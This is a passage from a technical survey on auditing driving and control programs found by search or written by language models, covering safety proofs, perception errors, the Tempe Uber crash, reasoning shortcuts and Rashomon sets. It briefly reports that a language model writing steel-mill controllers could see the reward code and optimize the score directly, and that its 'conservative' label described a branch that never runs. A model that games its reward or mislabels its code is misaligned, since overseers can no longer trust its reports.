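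When one car follows another, RSS provides most of the argument. The set contains the states from which the rear car can still stop in time, given the assumed response time and braking. The developer must then prove that the rear car always starts braking, at 4 m/s² or more in the earlier example, before it would leave the set. The case analysis shows that the program enters its deceleration phase early enough, but not how hard the car brakes, which depends on `Query`, the planner, the controller and the tyres.

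Suppose the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s². It is 33.5 metres behind the front car, exactly the safe distance, when the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs 50.4 metres to respond and stop but has only 39.8, the original gap plus the 6.3 metres that the front car covers. It hits the front car, even though every statement proved about the program is still true. A car running the searched program would usually have more room, since it starts to decelerate at 62.6 metres, but that helps only if the program commands enough braking in the deceleration phase.

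A proof of this kind also assumes that the program receives correct distances and speeds. Even if the program is perfect, the conclusion that the vehicle "does not collide" therefore depends on the vehicle, the road conditions and assumptions about other drivers, as well as on the program, which is the only one of these that program search changes.

### Checking code that a language model wrote

Language models can write controllers faster than people can read them, which makes automatic checking more attractive. The most thorough example comes from steelmaking. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write Python programs that control the rolling of hot steel slabs. At each pass between the rollers, a program sets how much to thin the slab, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The researchers then ran an automatic audit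 on 174 of these programs. The audit examines the code's structure, tries to prove a list of properties with the Z3 solver, and tests any it cannot prove on 207 inputs. The median audit took 0.05 seconds.

"Monotonic" in these results means that one quantity never reverses direction as another grows:

| Property | Proved | Refuted | Left to testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thins the slab past its target | 174 | 0 | 0 |
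| Never exceeds the permitted thinning per pass | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Never requests negative thinning | 174 | 0 | 0 |
| Waiting time monotonic in grain size | 98 | 0 | 76 |
| Rolling speed monotonic in force | 45 | 2 | 127 |
| Thinning monotonic in thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 |

The three safety properties held for every program. The other rows show the drawback of letting the model write unrestricted Python. The audit's translator could not handle some common constructions, such as array lookups, so the audit could only test the last property, not prove it, for all 174 programs. Thirteen programs failed the tests, which also missed a violation in the program with the highest reward.

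That program also had a fault that none of the listed properties covered. When it had to roll a slab from 100 millimetres down to 2, it got stuck at 5.400015 millimetres. The remaining 3.400015 millimetres were just over the 3.4 that it could remove in one pass, so the program skipped its finishing step and requested a pass of 0.5 millimetres. The simulator ignores any pass under one millimetre, so the program repeated the request until time ran out. It stalled like this in 5 of 42 unfamiliar cases. Someone reading the code would be unlikely to notice a fault that depends on 15 billionths of a metre. Siboni and colleagues point out that one extra property would have caught it: if at least a millimetre remains and the mill allows a pass of that size, the program must request one.

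A program that always returns a target speed of zero satisfies any rule against running into the vehicle ahead, so an auditor also has to check that the car makes progress, such as by pulling away from a junction when the way is clear.

A problem similar to the wet road example occurred in the rolling study. In 81 test cases, the best program exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple controller the researchers wrote by hand. The audit reported no error because the properties it checks cover the program's commands, not the resulting forces.

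An early version of the audit software kept old values for code it could not translate, so it produced invalid proofs of the last property in the table for 63 programs, including the best one. Siboni and colleagues found and corrected this and another error, which had made 22 sound programs appear to break the rules. They conclude that verification tools for generated code "need tests of their own".

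*Towards Neuro-symbolic Causal Rule Synthesis, Verification, and Evaluation* (Rehan, Ghahremani and Adriano, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for driving rules. A language model receives a goal such as "merge into heavy traffic" and a list of legal and physical principles, some from a formal version of German traffic law and some added by ChatGPT. It breaks the goal into conditions and translates each into logic. A verification stage would then check that the rules are correctly formed, do not contradict one another and preserve required safety properties.

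The experiment covers only the writing of the rules, in two scenarios. The model itself, GPT-4o mini, judged which conditions were necessary or sufficient. Two of the resulting rules, put into words, are:

```
no collision             if  safe distance in front, safe distance behind,
                             and no lane change
safe distance in front
and behind               if  traffic is not dense
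```

The two rules are clear and do not contradict each other, but together they falsely imply that a car that keeps its lane in light traffic cannot collide with anything. A solver given these rules as facts would prove this claim, even though a car can tailgate the only other vehicle on the road, or another car can pull out of a side street. The first rule is also supposed to express "driver maintains control of the vehicle", which is a different idea.

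Checks for form and consistency would not catch this mistake, but a person reading the two rules can spot it quickly. Rehan and colleagues make that easier by linking each rule to the goal and principles behind it. In the steel mill, by contrast, a solver could have found a fault that readers would miss, if someone had given it the right property. Reading is most useful for judging whether the assumptions and properties are right, while proof is most useful for checking their consequences over every input.

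### Verifying a neural network instead

A neural network is also a mathematical function, so a verifier can check it for the same properties. By 2018, a solver called Reluplex had proved properties of networks that warn aircraft of possible collisions, for example that they do not raise false alerts under stated conditions. Verma and colleagues could not do the same for their racing network. Researchers had tested Reluplex on networks up to 300 units wide, and the racing network had three layers of 600 units.

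Verifiers have improved since then, so these sizes are a poor guide to what is possible now, but verification is still difficult for the same reason. In the most common type of network, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network behaves differently for each combination. If the racing network is of this type, its 1,800 main units allow up to 2¹⁸⁰⁰ combinations, though a good verifier rules out most of them without checking them individually. The smoothness proof for the racing program has only four combinations, from two branches at each of two steps.

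But a network for driving decisions can be much smaller than that. The one that Zeng and colleagues compared with ADRD has two layers of 128 units and takes in named quantities such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. It is narrower than networks that Reluplex could handle. A developer could quite possibly prove that such a network never chooses to speed up when the gap is below a stated distance. A verifier can also fail on a Python program that uses arrays and helper functions, as happened in the steel-rolling audit. Whether a proof is feasible depends more on the size and form of the decision module than on whether it is a program or a network.

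The program has a clearer advantage once a check fails. If a solver finds that the car does not decelerate at 60 metres behind a vehicle travelling at 12 m/s, an engineer can trace the result to the coefficient 1.87, change it and quickly rerun every proof, at half a second each. A solver would find the same counterexample in a small network, but no single weight would be responsible for it. The usual fix is more training, which can change the network's decisions in scenes unrelated to the fault.

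## What the perception networks leave hidden

Because Sun and colleagues' program received its description of the scene from the simulator, its collision rates of 4 to 20 per cent do not reflect any errors in detecting other vehicles. Most of the other programs also took their inputs from a simulator or from processed recordings, so their results do not predict how they would drive with learned perception.

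On a road, neural networks would have to compute every perception feature (a quantity or label the program takes as input) from camera, lidar and radar data. A network can measure an object wrongly, miss it, mistake it for something else, or attach a name such as "pedestrian" to something other than pedestrians. These failures need different remedies, and a margin in the program's rules helps with only some of them.

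### A correct rule with a wrong gap

In the earlier example, a car travels at 15 m/s, 60 metres behind another at 10 m/s, and the searched rule decelerates when the gap is below 62.6 metres. If the network overestimates the gap by 5 per cent, the program receives 63 metres and follows instead of decelerating. The program has no fault, and everything proved about it still holds for the 63-metre gap it received.

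An error in the other car's speed can have the same effect, because the safe distance depends on that speed. If the network outputs 11.1 m/s instead of 10, the boundary drops to 59.9 metres and the program follows. Smaller errors can also combine. Neither a gap 2 per cent too long nor a speed 7 per cent too high would change the decision alone, but together they would. A developer who tests each output separately could therefore miss this combined effect.

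This particular mistake is fairly harmless because the coefficient of 1.87 in effect gives the rule a margin for error. If the speeds are right, the program decelerates at every gap shorter than the safe distance, even when the network overestimates the gap by up to 87 per cent. A developer can include such an error range in the proof, and a solver can do the same for errors in speed.

Establishing that the network stays within the range is much harder. Nobody has a formal description of every image that contains a car, so the developer has to measure the errors on recorded scenes and hope that the recordings include the worst ones. The range also doesn't cover a vehicle that the network misses, like the stationary lorry in the earlier example, and no coefficient can correct for that.

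A log of the program's reasoning would not reveal these errors, because it starts with the numbers the network supplied. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) describes a planner whose reasoning is "all traceable throughout". A camera network outputs facts about nearby objects, a language model proposes rules for the scene, and a logic solver combines these with fixed safety rules to reach a decision. A neural planner then turns the decision into a path.

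In the paper's main example, the car is travelling at 6.9 m/s when a pedestrian crosses 4.5 metres ahead. The time to collision is given as 0.89 seconds, which triggers a safety rule, and the solver returns "yield" with a target speed of zero. An engineer can trace the decision back to the 0.89 seconds but no further. At 6.9 m/s the car would cover 4.5 metres in 0.65 seconds, and the paper does not explain the difference.

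Wei and AbdAlmageed tested the planner on nuScenes, a set of recorded drives. The planner's paths overlapped another road user in 0.075 per cent of frames, compared with 0.09 per cent for MomAD, the neural planner used as a baseline. Perception errors affect this score because the planner works from camera images. But the paper does not measure how often a false fact led to a wrong decision, and the recorded traffic could not react to the car.

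### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software recorded:

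| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
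| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The middle column contains perception errors, since the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The right-hand column also depends on explicit design rules. The software predicted an object's movement from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned to its label, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only if they were near a crosswalk.

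The woman was walking steadily across the road, but each time the software changed her label, it discarded the history of her movement. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software treated her as travelling along the lane like other traffic.

Another rule delayed the braking. The software did not brake harder than 7 m/s², or increase its braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms. If a collision was still unavoidable after the delay, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards a phone, and the car hit the woman at about 63 km/h.

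The recorded speeds suggest that a correct prediction would still have helped 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 within its own braking limits. By then the software had been tracking the woman for three seconds. If it had kept her earlier positions, it could probably have predicted that she was crossing, even while labelling her a "bicycle".

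By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid hitting her. Even without the delay, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h under the same limits, because its braking had to build up slowly. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have cut the speed at impact to about 37 km/h.

The sensors detected the woman in time, and the system reported no faults. But the classification failed, and explicit rules turned its unstable labels into wrong predictions and held back the brakes. The NTSB nevertheless gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators, the woman's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

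After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. But it also labelled the woman correctly when she was 88 metres away, so the simulation does not show whether the new rules would have been enough without better perception.

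Each of the old rules fit in a sentence, and a careful auditor could have objected to them. An auditor who read "when the label changes, discard the earlier positions" might well have asked what happens if the label changes every half-second. But the auditor could not have learned from the rules alone that labels did change that often, because that information was in the perception system's logs.

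### When "pedestrian" does not mean pedestrian

The software in Tempe mislabelled one person, but a network can also learn the wrong meaning for a label and apply it consistently. This is harder to notice because the car may still drive well. It can happen when a developer connects a perception network to a set of rules and trains the network only on the final decisions. This avoids having to mark pedestrians and traffic lights by hand, because recordings of human driving already contain the decisions. The programs of Sun and colleagues are differentiable, so a developer could attach a perception network to one and train the network this way.

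Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call the result a reasoning shortcut: the system makes correct decisions from wrong concepts. A concept here is a named fact about the scene, such as "red light". Their example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. A network that swaps the two concepts makes every decision correctly:

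| On the road | Correct network | Swapped network | Decision with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Pedestrian | Stop |
| Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Red light | Stop |
| Both | Both | Both | Stop |

The swap is one of 26 ways to get the concepts wrong and still get every decision right. An empty road must produce "neither", because only that description lets the car go. Each of the other three scenes can produce any of the three descriptions that make the car stop, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to assign concepts to scenes, of which only one is correct.

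More data of the same kind would not help. If f is the learned network, f* the correct one and β the rules, training can at best achieve the equation on the left:

$$\beta(f(x)) = \beta(f^*(x)) \;\text{ for every scene } x \quad\not\Rightarrow\quad f = f^*$$

The equation on the right does not follow if the rules map two different descriptions to the same decision, even with unlimited, error-free recordings. Any useful driving rule does this, since there are many reasons to stop.

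The swap becomes dangerous when someone changes the rules. Suppose a developer reuses the network in an ambulance, which may pass a red light on an emergency call if nobody is crossing. The network labels a pedestrian as a red light, and the ambulance drives on. An auditor could have proved beforehand that the ambulance always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true. That proof would be valid, but it wouldn't protect pedestrians, because the network sets "pedestrian" to true at red lights instead. Even in an ordinary car, the explanations would be wrong, because after stopping for a pedestrian the car would report a red light as the reason.

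Quantities can have the same problem if a developer trains the network and the program's coefficients together. Suppose the network learns to output every gap in half-metres, and the two coefficients double from 1.87 and 2.16 to 3.74 and 4.32. The program still picks the same phase in every scene, but an auditor who read 3.74 would conclude that the car keeps twice as much distance as it does.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder shortcut that can arise when the rules provide most of the training signal. A network can satisfy the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never reporting a pedestrian.

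### Experiments on dashcam images

Researchers study these shortcuts using BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. The task is to decide which of four actions are safe: moving forward, stopping, turning left or turning right. People also annotated each image with 21 yes-or-no concepts that give the reasons, so researchers can train a network on the actions alone and check its concepts afterwards. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts seven combinations of concepts that lead to "forward" under the rules and 280 that lead to "stop". Training on the decision to stop therefore gives a network very little information about which concepts are correct.

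Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how bad the concepts can get. They used DeepProbLog, a system that attaches logical rules to a neural network, and compared ordinary training with two ways of using 126 annotated images. They scored the concepts by F1, the measure that Shah and colleagues used for mouse behaviour, and by collapse, which measures how far the network merges different concepts (lower is better):

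| Training | Concept F1 | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.08 ± 0.13 | 0.82 ± 0.06 |
| Pretrained on the annotated images | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Prototypes from the annotated images | 0.16 ± 0.15 | 0.35 ± 0.11 |

With a score of 0.08, the concept names are almost useless to an auditor. Shortcuts may not be the only reason for the low score, because a network that recognises little in the images would also score badly. But the high collapse suggests that the network used a few combinations of concepts for many different scenes, as expected if the rules accept any of 280 reasons for stopping.

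The prototype method clearly reduced the merging of concepts. The evidence that it made the concepts more accurate is weaker, since the difference between 0.08 and 0.16 is smaller than the spread of either result. Even 0.16 is far too low for anyone to rely on an explanation such as "stopped for a pedestrian".

In another test, Andolfi and Giunchiglia kept the annotated images and added increasing numbers of images without concept annotations. The standard network's concepts got much worse, while the prototype version's did not. The additional data damaged the part of the standard system that an auditor would need to read, even though a developer might expect more driving data to improve every part.

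Dashcam recordings rarely include the situations that would expose a shortcut. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) therefore provides SDD-OIA, a generator of artificial street scenes with the same concepts and actions as the recordings. Researchers choose the concepts before the software draws the scene, so they know the correct answers without annotating anything. They can also test the ambulance rule on scenes missing from the training data.

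Training a single network on everything, without written rules, does not seem to avoid the problem. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take in images and text, on SDD-OIA. Models fine-tuned end to end struggled to learn the driving rules, but fine-tuning helped them recognise concepts in unfamiliar scenes. These results favour using networks for recognition and writing the rules separately.

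### Fixing the meaning of a concept

The most direct remedy is concept supervision, in which people annotate the concepts and the network trains on those annotations as well as on the decisions. This can prevent shortcuts, but it takes a lot of work. Annotating the 126 images in the BDD-OIA experiment took 2,646 yes-or-no answers, and these were not nearly enough.

Prototypes are meant to make each annotation go further. The network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the prototype for a concept is the average of these lists over the annotated examples. The network then classifies a new image by its distance from each prototype. If its squared distance is 1 from "pedestrian" and 3 from "no pedestrian", the probability of a pedestrian is

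$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1} + e^{-3}} = 0.88$$

Training on decisions still adjusts the network, but the annotated examples continue to anchor the concepts at every step.

On a handwritten-digit task where the system learns only from the sum of two digits, the method raised the F1 score for DeepProbLog's concepts from 0.04 to 0.96 with one annotated image per digit. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also tried three older remedies on this task: encouraging the network to use a wider range of concepts, making it reconstruct the image from its concepts, and annotating every 4 and 9. None reliably solved the problem alone. Together they raised the score to at least 0.95 for two of the three systems tested, but only to 0.35 for the third.

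The gap between 0.96 on digits and 0.16 on street scenes is a reason to be cautious about any remedy tested mainly on digits. Each digit has its own image and there are only ten kinds, while a street scene contains many objects at once, some of them small or partly hidden.

A developer can also reduce the number of possible shortcuts by training on several tasks that use the same concepts. Suppose the training data for the rule about pedestrians and red lights also include ambulances on emergency calls, which stop only for pedestrians. At a red light with no pedestrian, a car must stop and an ambulance must go, and only the correct description of the scene produces both actions. If there is a pedestrian, both vehicles must stop whether or not the light is red, so the description of either scene must include a pedestrian but may or may not include a red light. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4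 possibilities instead of 27, and "pedestrian" has the right meaning in all four.

This doesn't require anyone to annotate concepts, but the developer needs recordings of ambulances at red lights, both with and without people crossing. The rules also have to treat the two concepts differently somewhere. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) turns this requirement into a check that a developer can run on the rules. The check tests whether the rules allow exactly one assignment of concepts, and traces any others to symmetries, such as two concepts that the rules treat alike. An auditor could ask for the result before looking at any images.

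According to Marconato and colleagues, finding an effective remedy for shortcuts that doesn't need a lot of annotation is still an open problem. Production cars may be less exposed to shortcuts than these experiments suggest if their developers train object detectors on annotated objects. The risk is greatest for concepts without annotations and for networks that developers keep training through the rules.

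### Passing uncertainty to the rules

If a developer cannot remove the errors, the program can take them into account. The network can supply a range for a quantity instead of a single number. If its estimate of the gap is never more than 5 per cent too long, a reading of 63 metres means that the true gap is at least 60. A program that uses the lower figure slows down, as it should. However, the car now slows down at any reading below 65.7 metres instead of 62.6, even when the reading is exact.

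This works only if the stated uncertainty is accurate, and for concepts it often isn't. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, found that existing systems were highly confident in concepts they had got wrong. Their method, BEARS, trains several networks to make good decisions while using different concepts, then averages their outputs. If one network labels both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another labels both as "pedestrian", the average is 50 per cent for each label. The networks still agree about green lights, so a user can tell which concepts to distrust.

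With the ordinary rule, both networks make the car stop, so their disagreement does not matter. In the ambulance, one network's concepts would let it drive on past a pedestrian and the other's would stop it. A developer could require all the networks to agree before the ambulance goes. It would then stop for pedestrians, but it would also stop at every empty red light, which the new rule was meant to let it cross, because one network labels those lights as pedestrians.

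BEARS improved the confidence estimates of three kinds of system on four datasets, including BDD-OIA, without making their decisions less accurate. It needs no concept annotations for this, but the developer has to train and run several networks. It can also identify the images on which annotation would help most. The experiments did not test driving, so they do not show how often a car that stopped when confidence was low would stop unnecessarily. The method also relies on the networks learning different shortcuts, because if they all learned the same one, their average prediction would be wrong but still have high confidence.

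### Monitors at the boundary

A runtime monitor is software that checks the outputs of other components while the car is driving. In NeuroStrata, Zheng and colleagues propose writing requirements for every layer of perception and using monitors to enforce some of them. For example, a pedestrian and a vehicle must not occupy the same space, lane boundaries must match the map, and the combined sensor readings must be accurate to within 0.1 metres. They would also analyse how errors spread from one layer to the next. A gap error of 0.1 metres could change the searched rule's decision to decelerate only when the true gap was within 0.1 metres of the boundary.

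A monitor can check whether objects overlap, because that check needs only the network's outputs. It cannot check the 0.1 metres directly, since nobody knows the true distance while the car is moving. It could compare lidar with radar, but would miss an error that affected both. It would also pass a scene in which the network had missed a pedestrian or consistently swapped two concepts, because the outputs would still be consistent with one another. Zheng and colleagues have not tested the monitors on driving.

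In the Tempe recordings, the woman's label had changed several times by 2.5 seconds before impact, when the car could still have stopped. A simple monitor could have flagged any object whose label kept changing, and a rule could then have assumed that the object might move into the car's lane.

Volvo had also built the car with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both while its own software was driving, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars interfered with each other. The NTSB found that this had removed a layer of protection. Uber later changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's system on. A second detector does not depend on the main system's labels, so it can respond to an object that the main system has misclassified.

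Any additional safeguard can also brake the car unnecessarily, which was why Uber had introduced the one-second delay. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The car in Tempe had been travelling at about 70 km/h.

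## What the search leaves unexplained

Even with accurate inputs, a readable program and a valid proof, an auditor can still ask why the search returned this program rather than another. Sun and colleagues, for example, say only that the change in the minimal safety distance coefficient from 1.5 to 1.87 is reasonable. If an engineer had chosen 1.87 by hand, an auditor could ask them why, though they might not have a good answer either. With a search, the auditor has to work out the reasons from what went into the search and whatever the developer recorded.

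### Operations, drivers and constants

The program's form depends partly on the designers, who chose the inputs, the twelve operations and the number of cells. Every cell has to hold an operation, so the finished program always has twelve between `Filter` and `Query`, even if the task needs only five. Unless one of the seven unnamed operations passes its input on unchanged, some steps may be there only because a cell could not be empty. An auditor might then look for a purpose that those steps don't have.

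Other reasons for the program's decisions come from the people who supplied the demonstrations. If they were tired, or unusually careful because someone was recording them, the program may have copied that. The finished code does not record who they were or which drives the developer threw away.

Complete recordings can still leave a constant undetermined. In the earlier example of a car at 15 m/s behind another at 10 m/s, the safe distance was 33.5 metres. If half the drivers slow down whenever the gap is under 50 metres, and the other half whenever it is under 75, a program that must either slow down or not will disagree with half of them at any gap between 50 and 75 metres. Every threshold in that range therefore has the same error, so any coefficient from 1.5 to 2.2 fits this scene equally well. The search still has to return one number, which may depend on where the search started and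 how large its steps were.

A developer can check whether the data support a coefficient of 1.87 by varying it and scoring the program again. If the score is flat between 1.5 and 2.2, the data give no reason to prefer 1.87, and someone can choose the value on safety grounds instead. Sun and colleagues do not report such a test in their main paper.

### The discarded discriminator

The objective is harder to examine. The racing programs of Verma and colleagues came from a search with a written reward. An auditor who thinks the reward undervalues staying near the centre line can point to the relevant term and dispute it. In adversarial imitation, the objective is a neural network called the discriminator, which the developer no longer needs after training.

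Saving the final discriminator would not help much. With unlimited data and training, the best discriminator would return

$$D(s,a) = \frac{p}{p+h}$$

where p is how often the program's driving contains scene s with decision a, and h is how often the human driving does. Say that at a gap of 55 metres the humans keep following 30 per cent of the time, and an early version of the program does so 60 per cent of the time. If such scenes are equally common in both sets of drives, D is 0.67 and the cost of following, log D, is −0.41. Once the program also follows 30 per cent of the time, D is 0.5 and the cost is −0.69. The decision and the scene are the same, but the cost has changed because the program has.

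With an ideal discriminator, training still has the fixed overall aim of making the program's mix of scenes and decisions match the human one. But an auditor cannot tell from that aim how heavily each decision was penalized at any point in training. If training succeeded completely, the last discriminator would return 0.5 for everything and contain no trace of why the program slows at 62.6 metres. To reconstruct the reasons, the auditor would need copies of the discriminator from throughout training, and none of them would be readable.

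A discriminator can also use irrelevant differences. If the recorded steering trembles slightly and the program's does not, the discriminator can tell them apart by the tremble alone, and training will push the program towards trembling. An auditor could measure trembling in the finished program, but only if they thought to check for it.

### Seeds and rejected candidates

The search also draws program structures at random. If Sun and colleagues tried at most 500 of 8.9 trillion structures, a different random seed (the number that starts the sequence of draws) would have produced an almost entirely different 500. Their main paper gives no seeds and reports no repeated searches or rejected programs.

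The number of programs a search rejects changes what the winner's score means. If a search tests 1,000 programs 50 times each, and each program's true collision rate is 10 per cent, the chance that any one of them finishes without a collision is 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a per cent. About five will therefore have a perfect record by luck. The developer picks one of them and reports no collisions in 50 trials. An auditor who didn't know about the other 999 would reasonably put the program's collision rate below 7 per cent, but one who did would ask for 50 new trials, in which it would collide about five times.

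### Programs that tie

A score can also fail to separate programs that differ in a way that matters. Here are two invented rules, with speeds in metres per second:

```
A:  if closing_speed > 3   then slow, else hold
B:  if lead_accel    < -1  then slow, else hold
```

Rule A slows the car when it is catching up with the vehicle ahead, and rule B when the vehicle ahead is braking. In the recordings, the car only ever caught up with another vehicle because that vehicle had braked:

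| Scene | Closing speed | Acceleration of vehicle ahead | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady traffic | 0 | 0 | Hold | Hold |
| Vehicle ahead pulls away | −2 | +1 | Hold | Hold |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 4 | −3 | Slow | Slow |
| Stationary lorry (never recorded) | 20 | 0 | Slow | Hold |

The two rules are equally short, both sound sensible, and they give the same decision in every recorded scene, so the search returns one of them at random. If it returns rule B, the car drives into the lorry.

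Researchers call models that perform almost equally well on the same data a Rashomon set. Such sets are common. *REALITrees* (2026) notes that the best-fitting decision tree is rarely unique, and that training error alone cannot distinguish the candidates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measured how often such models disagreed on data used to predict reoffending. One model within 1 per cent of the best model's accuracy made a different prediction from the best model for about 17 per cent of people. For 44 per cent of people, at least one model within that margin did so.

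However, counting near-equal programs exaggerates the problem because many are the same rule written differently. For example, "If the gap is short, then if the road is wet, slow" makes the same decisions as a tree that checks whether the road is wet first. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) found a substantial number of such duplicates on four datasets.

In a small language, a developer could show an auditor most of the other programs that fit the data well. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible decision trees of depth four, too many to list, but only a tiny fraction of them fit the data well. The PRAXIS algorithm (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026, *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*) regularly finds almost all of these. It discards a branch of the search as soon as a quick estimate suggests that no tree on that branch will score well enough.

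In *Compressing Collections of Trees with Decision Equivalence*, McTavish, Seltzer and colleagues (2026) then remove the duplicates. Their algorithm maintains a list of test inputs on which no two of the trees kept so far give all the same answers. If a new tree's answers match those of a kept tree on the whole list, the algorithm compares the two in full. It either establishes that they agree on every possible input or finds an input on which they differ and adds it to the list. Fully comparing two 30-leaf trees involves at most about 900 pairs of leaves.

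For rules A and B, the algorithm would return a scene such as the stationary lorry. The auditor could then decide what the car should do there without knowing why the search preferred one rule. The published version handles trees with two possible answers, so it would need an extension to handle a program that chooses among five actions, like ADRD's.

In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 neural networks to copy the same expert at driving a simulated taxi in a grid world, changing only the random seed. The task was to complete five passenger trips without running out of fuel. Using a verification tool, the researchers found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always succeeded, while the other 18 did not reliably complete the task. When they extended the task to seven trips for five of the 82, the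 networks' chances of success were 0, 0, 18, 94 and 100 per cent.

No test or proof on the original task could have distinguished those five. But the networks receive the number of completed trips as an input, and in the longer task that number goes beyond anything in training, which probably explains part of the result. A short program might not use that input, and a reader could check whether it does.

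The evidence from real driving scenes concerns explaining a car's actions, not controlling the car. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) trained 100 tree-based models on the nuScenes recordings to identify which object had caused the car's action. The models' performance differed by at most 2 per cent. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), agreement between their rankings of input importance averaged only 0.32, and for a group of 32 neural networks it was 0.07. The tree-based models' rankings did agree fairly well on the few most influential inputs. An auditor who uses one such model to explain why the car stopped can probably trust the top of its ranking more than the rest.

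### When a language model makes the proposals

Language models can give a written reason for each candidate program, which gradient descent and enumeration do not. In the steel-rolling study by Siboni and colleagues, the model described three strategies in English and justified its choice of one before writing any code. In an excerpt from one search log, the model attributed a low score at iteration 9 to its basic approach to thinning the slab. At iteration 10 it tried a radical change that halved the reward, and at iteration 14 it combined the old and new ideas and reached the best score in the excerpt.

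The notes record what the model wrote, but the reasons for its choices are in its weights. The searches kept returning to conventional metallurgical methods, and the log doesn't show whether this was because the model rated them best or because they were most common in its training data. The instructions also included the complete reward code, so the model could optimize for the score directly.

The stated reasons can also be wrong about the code. The best program contains a branch labelled "conservative" that splits the last stretch of thinning into two passes. The branch can never run, because an earlier line finishes the slab in every case where it would apply. An auditor who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that the program takes this precaution.

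Siboni and colleagues also measured how much the search's outcome depends on luck. They ran 52 separate searches of up to 30 iterations each, 730 iterations in total, and later tried a restart schedule that the computer scientist Michael Luby and colleagues proposed in 1993. The schedule suits problems in which nobody knows in advance how long a run should be. It mixes many short runs with a few long ones, with lengths in the pattern 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4 and so on, here multiplied by five.

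| Search | Runs | Iterations | Median of each run's best reward | Best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate runs | 52 | 730 | 30.4 | 55.5 |
| Restart schedule | 15 | 160 | 34.4 | 51.6 |
| Restart schedule, earlier winners shown to the model | 15 | 160 | 43.2 | 48.3 |

A simple hand-written controller scored 41.0, which was better than a typical run of the search, and only one run in 52 found the program that scored 55.5. Half the runs had found their best program by iteration 4. Runs of 10 to 20 iterations made the best use of a fixed budget, because shorter runs stopped before refinement had helped much and longer ones used iterations on small gains. Showing the model earlier winning programs raised the typical result but not the best one, though there was only one campaign with them and one without, so this could be chance.

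All the candidates were tested on the same eight cases, and the model received a detailed breakdown of each result. This risks overfitting, in which a search finds programs that suit the tests but not the task. Still, the rankings held up fairly well. The correlation between rank on 81 similar cases and rank on 42 more unusual ones was 0.94 for the 156 programs from the first restart campaign and 0.67 for the 18 programs from the run that produced the overall winner.

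The winner's margin over the hand-written controller was less robust. It was 14.5 points on the eight search cases and 14.2 on the 81 similar ones, but only 4.6 on the 42 unusual ones, where the winner sometimes stalled. A group of four programs averaged 58.7 on the unusual cases, compared with the winner's 41.8. For each job, the researchers simulated all four and kept the best result. A steel mill can do this before rolling a slab, but a car could do it only by predicting what other drivers will do.

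All these cases ran in one simulator, so the correlations cannot show whether the programs exploit its errors. For instance, ADRD developed its tactics in a simulator where cars cannot stop, and more test drives there would not expose the problem.

### Inspecting the history with EvoMaestro

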